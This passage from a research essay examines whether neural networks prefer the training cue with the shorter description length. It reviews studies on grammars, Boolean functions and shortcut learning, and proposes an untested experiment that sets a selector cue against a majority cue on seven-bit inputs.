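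The totals also depend on counting each pattern only once. The networks saw about 417 sentences for each pattern in the diverse set. If we count every sentence, the linear grammar's advantage in encoding the patterns grows from 23 nats to about 9,600, far more than the 252 nats by which it is longer. The flat grammar would then have the lowest total of the four. Ahuja and colleagues counted patterns because they wanted to model sentence structure rather than word frequencies, following earlier work on how children might learn grammar. That choice is reasonable, but the agreement with the prediction depends on it. They also varied the settings that penalise large grammars and got consistent results, so the agreement does not depend on the exact prior.

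In a wider set of experiments, Ahuja and colleagues found that the training objective also affects which rule a network learns. They compared five objectives on up to five tasks, and only language modelling, in which the network predicts every word, consistently led to the hierarchical rule. When the task was to turn statements into questions, for example, networks trained by language modelling gave the hierarchical answer 76 per cent of the time on average. The other objectives scored the network on only part of the text, and none averaged more than 60 per cent, whatever the size of the network. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a network that has to predict whole sentences needs a grammar for whole sentences, and that such a grammar is shorter when it is hierarchical. If so, an experimenter has to decide what the two descriptions should describe before comparing their lengths.

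Recording the network's choice can also be complicated, because a network may contain both solutions. One partly trained network followed the hierarchical rule 30 per cent of the time. By switching off some of its attention heads (the components that look back at earlier words), the researchers extracted one subnetwork that always followed the hierarchical rule and another that always followed the linear one. An online essay, *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, describes a similar result from an informal experiment with handwritten digits, in which networks partly found both possible solutions.

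### Near misses

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, set two Boolean functions against each other, but in a prompt instead of a training set. They prompted OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with labelled strings of five to seven bits. Every label matched both the first bit and the majority of three other bits. When these two rules disagreed about a new string, the model followed the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, the model agreed with that rule more often, so it could use the longer rule when the shorter one didn't fit.

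The paper gives no description length for either rule. The Lempel-Ziv formula from the sampling studies gives 15 bits for copying the first of five bits and 30 bits for taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth, so the result agrees with the prediction. But GPT-4 had been trained on human text, and its choice may instead reflect which rules people usually write down.

In another experiment, they trained transformers on sequences of symbols from Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. A one-step chain, in which it depends only on the symbol just before it, is a special case of a three-step chain, so both descriptions fit its output. With three symbols and a sequence of 300, a standard approximation gives a length of about 25 bits for the one-step description and 222 for the three-step description. A transformer trained on both kinds of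 chain used the one-step description when it was sufficient, but one trained only on three-step chains did not. The preference for the shorter description therefore depended on the mixture of sequences in training.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) trains networks on data with two Boolean cues of chosen complexity, such as a parity of four bits and a parity of ten, but only the more complex cue always gives the right label. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies how transformers learn Boolean functions from noisy inputs, and measures simplicity by sensitivity, or how readily the output changes when an input bit flips. Sensitivity can differ from description length, since parity has the highest possible sensitivity but a short program.

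### Different questions

None of these researchers explains why direct tests are so rare. Some explain why they chose their own question or measure, and we can infer other reasons from how they worked.

Mingard and colleagues explicitly ask why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all, which they distinguish from the question of how to improve a network that already generalises well. To answer it, they need to show that training avoids the enormous number of complex functions that fit the data. A trend across many functions can show this, and a contest between two simple functions would add very little. It is reasonable to infer that this is why they never ran such a contest, although their seven-input networks could have trained on two cues as easily as on one target.

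The simplicity-bias bound is one-sided, so a network that adopted the cue with the longer description would not have refuted it. This may also have discouraged people who work on the bound from combining the two kinds of experiment, though no author gives it as a reason.

Researchers on shortcuts wanted instead to predict or prevent failures. A measure of how easily a network learns each cue is enough for that, even if it makes the explanation partly circular. Paren acknowledges that the term availability sidesteps the lack of an agreed definition of "simple". *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* argues that how easily a network learns something depends not only on how much information it must learn but also on the shape of the loss landscape, meaning how the training error changes as the weights change. This is a reason to measure ease directly when predicting shortcuts. Shortcut researchers therefore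 did not need description lengths, although this does not prevent anyone from calculating them.

### Choosing a measure

The sampling studies measured complexity in a way that does not work for the cues shortcut researchers usually study. Lempel-Ziv complexity, as those studies applied it, requires the function's output for every possible input. Listing these outputs is easy with seven binary inputs, but there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Nobody could write out a cue's truth table for such images, even if input order were not a problem.

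Measuring a cue's description length is a practical obstacle when the experimenter generates the images, because the program that draws a coloured shape already contains a definition of the colour and the shape. The obstacle is more serious for photographs, because there is no agreed program for recognising "texture" or "a cow", and two programmers could write programs of very different lengths that gave the same answer for almost every picture. For cues like these, the obstacle is close to one of principle, since there is no definite function to describe until someone chooses one.

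Researchers also saw little reason to choose between measures. Mingard and colleagues write that other measures give similar results, so there is "nothing fundamental about this particular choice". Paren likewise calls the various measures "likely to be highly correlated" except on specially constructed functions. If they are right, an experiment based on description length would usually give the same answer as one based on the number of parameters or the frequency of the function.

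*Neural Redshift* reports an experiment in which description length and frequency make different predictions on a fairly ordinary task. Each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on whether their sum left a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M, where M was 10, 7 or 4. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three cases but generalised only when M was 10. The programs that compute the three sets of labels differ in a single constant, so their lengths are nearly equal and description length predicts almost no difference between the cases. Frequency does predict a difference, because the label switches more often as M gets smaller.

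These networks learned each function separately, so the experiment did not set two cues against each other. But it suggests that the general correlation between measures is a poor reason to leave description length untested. Experimenters can construct functions on which the measures disagree, and those functions would show which measure, if any, networks follow.

### Cost and computability

Marty and colleagues give the amount of computation required as a reason for approximating prequential code lengths. An exact calculation would require training a new network for every additional example, so they retrain at only a few sample sizes, with exponentially growing gaps between them. For 50,000 examples, doubling the gap each time reduces the number of training runs from 50,000 to about 16. Researchers still have to repeat these runs for every cue, which takes a lot of computation with large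 networks.

The amount of computation required is a good explanation for why studies based on the learner's own code have used small networks. It does not explain why so few studies use an independent code, which is usually quick to compute. The lengths of the grammars follow from a formula, and a Lempel-Ziv score takes a fraction of a second. Training on two cues does not necessarily take much computation either. Paren carried out more than 50,000 training runs, including contests between parities whose description lengths can be worked out on paper. One more setting would have made the two cues equally predictive with little extra computation, although he would also have needed test examples on which they disagreed.

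The remaining obstacle sounds more fundamental. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity for every string, because the descriptions may be programs for a universal computer. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes the usual way around this, which is to restrict descriptions to a weaker language, such as context-free grammars, so that the experimenter can calculate the length of each one. Ahuja and colleagues did this, so they could compare the two rules before looking at what the networks had learned.

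Choosing a weaker language makes the test possible but narrows the claim it can support. If a network adopts the cue with the longer grammar, it does not favour short grammars of that kind. Someone who believes that networks favour low Kolmogorov complexity could still reply that the same cue has the shorter program in a general programming language. To answer this, the experimenter would need one cue to have the shorter description in any reasonable language.

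## Whether a clean test is feasible

No pair of cues could fully satisfy that demand, because anyone can invent a language in which the longer cue is a single command. But an experimenter can commit to several languages before training and choose two cues such that the same one is shorter in all of them. Seven binary inputs are enough to construct such a pair. The design below is an untested proposal, but we can calculate what it could detect.

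### A proposed experiment

The experimenter needs a small language for writing Boolean functions as formulas. Suppose its symbols are the seven inputs, the constant 1, and the operators "and", "or", "exclusive or" and "not". One bit marks whether a symbol is an operator. Two more bits pick one of the four operators, or three more pick one of the other eight symbols, so an operator takes 3 bits and an input takes 4. If each operator comes before the parts it applies to, the formulas need no brackets. Each extra input needs an operator to connect it, so it adds 7 bits to the formula.

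Balanced functions output 1 for exactly half of their input strings. Balanced functions that depend on exactly three inputs come in only four kinds, if we ignore the names of the inputs and swaps of 0 and 1. For each kind, the table gives the length of the shortest formula and the number of inputs, counting repeats, in the shortest "or of ands" expression. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) uses the second number as its complexity measure for Boolean functions. Average sensitivity is the average number of inputs that would change the output if flipped.

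| Function | Output | Shortest formula | Inputs in shortest "or of ands" | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 if the number of ones is odd | 18 bits | 12 | 3 |
| Conditional flip | The first input, reversed if the other two are both 1 | 18 bits | 7 | 2 |
| Selector | The second input if the first is 1, otherwise the third | 25 bits | 4 | 1.5 |
| Majority | The more common value | 32 bits | 6 | 1.5 |

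The main test would set a selector that reads inputs 1 to 3 against a majority that reads inputs 4 to 6. Neither cue depends on input 7. The selector has a shorter description in both languages, but the two cues have the same entropy, number of relevant inputs and average sensitivity.

Because these cues are balanced and depend on different inputs, they agree on exactly 64 of the 128 input strings. These 64 are the training set, so both cues have a predictivity of 100 per cent. Half of the training labels are ones. On the other 64 strings the cues give opposite labels, so each answer there matches only one cue.

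The experimenter would train a standard network from 1,000 random starting points, stopping each run when the network fits all 64 training labels. A run counts as adopting a cue if the trained network disagrees with that cue on at most three of the held-out strings. As a control, the experimenter would also test the majority of inputs 1 to 3 against the majority of inputs 4 to 6. A fully connected network treats all its inputs alike before training, so an uneven split between these two cues would reveal a fault in the experiment.

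Many runs may adopt neither cue. For example, a function that outputs 1 only when both cues do would fit all the training data and match each cue on half of the held-out strings. Its shortest formula takes 60 bits, so description length gives little reason to expect it, but it has lower entropy than either cue, and networks are often biased towards low-entropy functions. A network could also blend the cues. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the solution with the smallest coefficients splits its weight equally between terms that the training data cannot distinguish. A network that averaged the selector and the majority in this way would have an output near zero on every held-out string, so random variation in its starting weights would decide the labels.

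A small pilot would show how often a run adopts a cue. If only one in 20 does, the experimenter needs 20,000 starting points to get 1,000 useful results.

An experimenter can check the formula lengths against Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, averaged over all 5,040 orderings of the seven inputs. The main pair might fail this check. If the three relevant inputs come first in numerical order, with the selecting input at the front, the selector scores 38.5 bits and the majority 35. If they come last, both score 35. If the average also ranks the majority as simpler, the pair can still test formula length, but not the broader claim that networks favour whatever compresses well.

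Mingard deliberately trained networks on functions for which the measures give different results. The truth tables of these functions repeat a pattern of 5 or 13 digits, which makes the functions simple by LZ but not as "or of ands" expressions.

### What 1,000 runs could detect

If training follows the prior, both cues lie equally far below the simplicity-bias bound, and a = 1, the odds formula gives these predictions for 1,000 runs that each adopt one of the two cues.

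| Difference in length | Odds for the shorter cue | Expected runs that adopt the longer cue | Chance that no run does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 bits | 11 to 1 | 81 | Almost 0 |
| 7 bits | 128 to 1 | 8 | 0.04% |
| 10.5 bits | 1,448 to 1 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 14 bits | 16,384 to 1 | 0.06 | 94% |

With seven inputs, LZ complexity changes in steps of 3.5 bits, so only about three steps fall within the measurable range. At larger differences, the experimenter would learn which cue won but not by how much. Each additional bit of range doubles the number of runs needed. At a difference of 14 bits, the experimenter would need about 131,000 runs for the longer cue to appear eight times on average.

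Within the range, 1,000 runs give a fairly precise answer. If eight of them adopted the longer cue at a difference of 7 bits, a 95 per cent confidence interval for a would run from about 0.85 to 1.17. But that interval accounts only for random variation between runs, and it is valid only if the cues lie equally far below the bound, which is not guaranteed. If the selector lay 9 bits further below the bound than the majority, the majority would win by 4 to 1. More runs on the same pair would give the same misleading result with greater precision.

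The remedy is to test many pairs of cues. Alaskandarani and Dingle found that guessing the simpler output picked the more probable one 63 per cent of the time in the map with the most complete data. If shorter cues win at that rate, an experimenter would need about 115 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the result from coin tossing at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If they win 80 per cent of the time, about 20 pairs would be enough. Running a very small network 1,000 times for each of 115 pairs would take 13 days on one processor, at ten seconds per run. By comparison, the longest of Paren's runs took over two days on a graphics processor.

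A pair made by renaming the inputs of a cue adds no evidence, because a fully connected network treats the renamed cue the same way. The four kinds of function in the table allow only six pairs of different kinds, so most of the pairs in the test would have to use cues with four or more relevant inputs. Such cues share some of their inputs, so a computer would have to check that they agree on exactly 64 strings.

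It would also be better not to choose the cues by hand, since functions that people find easy to describe may be unusual in other ways. Erturk and colleagues' method for sampling strings at a chosen level of complexity could supply the cues. It flips one digit at a time, which would upset the balance between zeros and ones, but swapping a 0 with a 1 instead would preserve it.

A finer complexity measure would help place cues between the LZ steps. Context tree weighting gives values on a continuous scale, and Erturk and colleagues divided its range into intervals of half a bit. But the finer scale doesn't make it a more valid measure, because like LZ it depends on the order of the truth table. The experimenter would have to average it over orderings too.

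#### Measuring the prior directly

Estimating the prior odds would be the most informative addition, because it would show whether a surprising result came from the prior or from training. With seven inputs, either cue might be too rare to appear in a sample of random networks, but using four inputs would largely avoid this problem.

In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) studied a network with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit acts as a single "and" term and each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. They report that 10^8 random draws of this network with four inputs produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. An experimenter could use such a sample to estimate the prior odds for almost any pair of cues.

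The main contest can fit into four inputs with a small change. The selector returns the second input if the first is 1, and the reverse of the third input otherwise. The majority reads the second, third and fourth inputs. The two cues agree on exactly eight of the 16 strings. The "not" that reverses the third input adds 3 bits to the selector's formula, bringing it to 28 bits, compared with 32 for the majority. With a = 1, the predicted odds fall to 16 to 1.

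Sampling random networks also removes the effect of learning speed. With only eight training labels, an experimenter could draw networks at random and keep those that fit the labels. If these networks relied on the same cue as trained ones, the speed of gradient descent could not explain why, because the sampled networks were never trained.

The assumption that a = 1 also needs checking for each network. In the discrete network, the prior can be far more lopsided than this implies. The function "copy the first input" takes one input to write as an "or of ands", while "parity of the first two inputs" takes four, counting repeats. For the network to compute either function in the standard way, no hidden unit may respond to a string that should get a 0. A random unit meets this condition with probability 1/3 for copying and 2/9 for parity, so it is 1.5 times as likely to meet it for copying.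 Mingard's network for seven inputs has 128 hidden units, which makes copying about 1.5^128, or 3 × 10^22, times as probable as parity, a ratio too large to measure in any feasible number of runs.

### Short programs that are hard to learn

Even if the shorter cue won most of these contests, its length might not be the reason. Parity shows that a function's length can be a poor guide to how easy it is to learn. The parity of seven inputs takes 46 bits in the formula language, or one line of ordinary code, but it has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any single input always changes the output.

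Mingard trained the discrete network on parities of one to seven inputs, using 16 to 96 of the 128 strings. Training used a random search that approximately samples from the prior restricted to functions that fit the training data. The network eventually learned parities of up to four inputs, but on parities of six or seven inputs it never did better than chance on new strings. For seven inputs, more training data made its test accuracy worse.

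A learner that always picks the shortest "or of ands" expression shows why. A term that covers a single string needs all seven inputs, but a term that covers two strings differing in one digit needs only six. Parity gives such neighbours opposite labels. If one of them is missing from the training data, the learner can shorten its expression by giving the missing string its neighbour's label, which is wrong. The more neighbours the learner has seen, the more such mistakes it can make.

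This learner fails on parity because it minimises description length. In its language, an expression for the parity of seven inputs has to mention inputs 448 times, the maximum for any function. The same failure would count against a preference for short descriptions in a language that includes "exclusive or", where parity is short to write. *On the inherent competition between valid and spurious inductive inferences* (2018) covers the search for the simplest function that fits incomplete data in both kinds of language, and notes that expressions built on "exclusive or" are fundamentally different.

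#### Sensitivity as a rival explanation

Abbe and colleagues proved a link between sensitivity and error. They measure noise stability: write the labels as −1 and 1, flip each input with a small probability δ, and average the product of the old and new labels. A function that noise never changes scores 1. For a parity of k inputs the stability is (1 − 2δ)^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. Their theorem covers fully connected networks trained by a noisy form of gradient descent on a balanced function, with as many irrelevant inputs added as the function already has. It says that

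error ≥ 1/2 − C × (noise stability)^(1/4)

where an error of 1/2 is what a network would get by always outputting zero. C grows with the length of training and the size of the network. If the stability falls fast enough as the number of inputs grows, no network of reasonable size can learn the function in a reasonable time.

The theorem is of little use for networks with seven inputs. With δ = 0.1, the parity of seven inputs has a stability of about 0.21, whose fourth root is 0.68. The lower bound on the error is therefore positive only if C is below about 0.74, which is unlikely after many training steps.

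Abbe and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles a contest between cues. They trained networks on strings of 11 inputs, each either −1 or 1, but held one input at 1 throughout training. Any product of inputs then gives the same training values with or without the constant input, so both versions fit the data equally well. A fully connected network and a transformer mostly learned the version with fewer inputs, and their errors were close to those expected if they ignored the constant input. An MLP-Mixer, an architecture that alternately mixes information across positions and across features, showed a weaker preference for that version.

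Abbe and colleagues contrast this bias towards products of few inputs with a bias towards short descriptions, which they suggest might favour the original function. In their four-input example, the original function multiplies the third input by the second if the first is 1, and by the fourth otherwise. With the second input held at 1, the networks tend to learn a function that returns the third input unchanged if the first is 1, and multiplies it by the fourth otherwise. They argue that the original may be shorter to describe because it always multiplies two neighbouring inputs.

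In the formula language, however, the version that the networks learn is shorter than the original function. If we write 1 as 0 and −1 as 1, multiplication becomes "exclusive or", and the learned version takes 18 bits while the original takes 32. The experiment therefore supports a bias towards products of few inputs, but it counts against description length only if we choose a language with a special command for neighbouring inputs.

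Later work suggests a way to test sensitivity by intervening on it. *Trapped by simplicity* reports that transformers settled on an incorrect function that was about as accurate as the target on noisy data. When the training objective also penalized high sensitivity, transformers could find the target instead. An experimenter could add the same penalty when setting the selector against the majority. Since these two cues have equal average sensitivity, the penalty should hardly affect the choice between them. If it did, a likely explanation would be some unmeasured difference in how the cues respond to noise.

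#### Learning speed

How quickly a network learns a cue depends on more than the cue itself. Paren trained transformers on a parity hidden in 18-bit strings. With 10,000 training steps and 8,000 different examples, the network labelled 76 per cent of test strings correctly. With the same number of steps and 80,000 examples, it labelled only about 51 per cent of its training strings correctly. Training on those 80,000 examples for ten times as many steps raised its accuracy to 100 per cent on both training and test strings. The rule's description length was the same in all three runs, but whether the network learned the rule depended on how many examples it saw and how often it saw them.

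In the proposed experiment, every run would continue until the network fits the training data, so that unfinished training isn't mistaken for a preference. But a network could still learn one cue first, which would leave no labels for the other to explain. The experimenter would therefore have to measure how quickly a network learns each cue alone. Both cues give the same labels on the shared training set, so this measurement would use all 128 strings, labelled by one cue at a time.

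The selector and the majority probably differ in this respect, because a single-layer perceptron can compute a majority by adding up the inputs but cannot compute a selector. The majority keeps this advantage even when the two functions have equal average sensitivity.

### Reading the results

Using the four kinds of function in the table, two cues can be set against each other in cases where the explanations lead to different predictions. Each cue would depend on its own three inputs.

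| Contest | Formula length predicts | Average sensitivity predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Selector or majority | Selector | No preference |
| Parity or conditional flip | No preference | Conditional flip |
| Conditional flip or majority | Conditional flip | Majority |
| Parity or selector | Parity | Selector |

A win for the selector over the majority would be good evidence for description length, because it would be hard to attribute to sensitivity and the majority is probably learned faster. A win for the majority would count against a preference for short descriptions in either language. It would not show that learning speed was the cause, but the experimenter could check whether the cue that networks learn faster when trained on it alone also wins in other contests.

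If networks preferred both the conditional flip and the selector to parity, sensitivity would explain both results and formula length would explain neither. But the "or of ands" measure would also predict both, because parity is the longest of the four functions in that language. Testing the conditional flip against the majority would not separate sensitivity from the "or of ands" measure either, because both predict a preference for the majority. To separate them, the experimenter would need cues that have more inputs and differ in one measure but not the other.

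Learning speed is harder to separate from description length, because length might have its effect through speed. If short functions take up more of the weight space, training may reach them sooner. Finding that networks adopt the cue they learn faster would then be consistent with both explanations. The evidence would favour speed over length if speed predicted which cue networks adopt when the cues have equal length, and length did not predict this when the cues are learned equally fast. The four-input version would add a check, because a preference due only to speed should disappear when the experimenter randomly samples networks that fit the data instead of training them.

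Several possible results would be inconclusive. If a network learned to copy one input rather than compute the parity of seven, the result would fit every explanation. If nearly all runs blended the cues, the few that didn't might not be typical. And if the network followed the longer cue in a single test, that would still be consistent with the one-sided simplicity-bias bound.

Even if formula length consistently predicted which cue networks used, the result would still depend on the language chosen for the formulas. It would be evidence of one particular bias, like the Lempel-Ziv prior that Sterkenburg discusses, and not of a preference for short programs in general.

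### From seven bits to images and language

A result for seven inputs would apply most directly to other small networks with binary inputs. The architecture matters even among these, as the MLP-Mixer shows, so the experimenter would have to repeat the contests with several kinds of network. Mingard acknowledges that the discrete network leaves a gap between theory and ordinary continuous networks, and that sampling becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

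Handwritten digits would be a manageable next step. Abbe and colleagues took their task from a benchmark of digit images, but studied only the logical rule because the complete function from pixels to labels is harder to describe. An experimenter could replace each of the seven input bits with an image of a 0 or a 1 and keep the selector and the majority as cues. The routine for reading digits might be thousands of bits long, but it would add the same amount to both cues' descriptions, so their lengths would still differ by about 7 bits.

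This cancellation fails for most cues in photographs, because different cues need different routines, whose lengths are unknown. The available estimates, such as those Marty and colleagues obtained from learning curves, depend on a particular learner. They therefore cannot show that a description length independent of the network would predict which cue the network uses.

Language models raise the same difficulty. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that choosing a complexity measure amounts to choosing a description language, and gives as an example the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. That measure assigns the same length to every function a given model can compute, so it cannot rank two cues the model might adopt.

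An experimenter could instead write the seven inputs as yes-or-no statements and train an existing language model on the cases where the selector and the majority agree. The formula lengths would stay the same. But, as with GPT-4, a preference for one rule might only reflect the model's pretraining text, which probably describes majority votes far more often than selectors.

Tabular data is probably the closest practical case. Paren speculates that effects like those he found with parities are most likely to appear in tabular or otherwise structured data, when computation is limited. If the columns are yes-or-no answers, the experimenter can write each of the two candidate rules as a formula and count its bits. But real columns are often correlated, and some combinations of answers may never occur. The two rules might then disagree on too few cases for the experimenter to tell which one the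 network learned.
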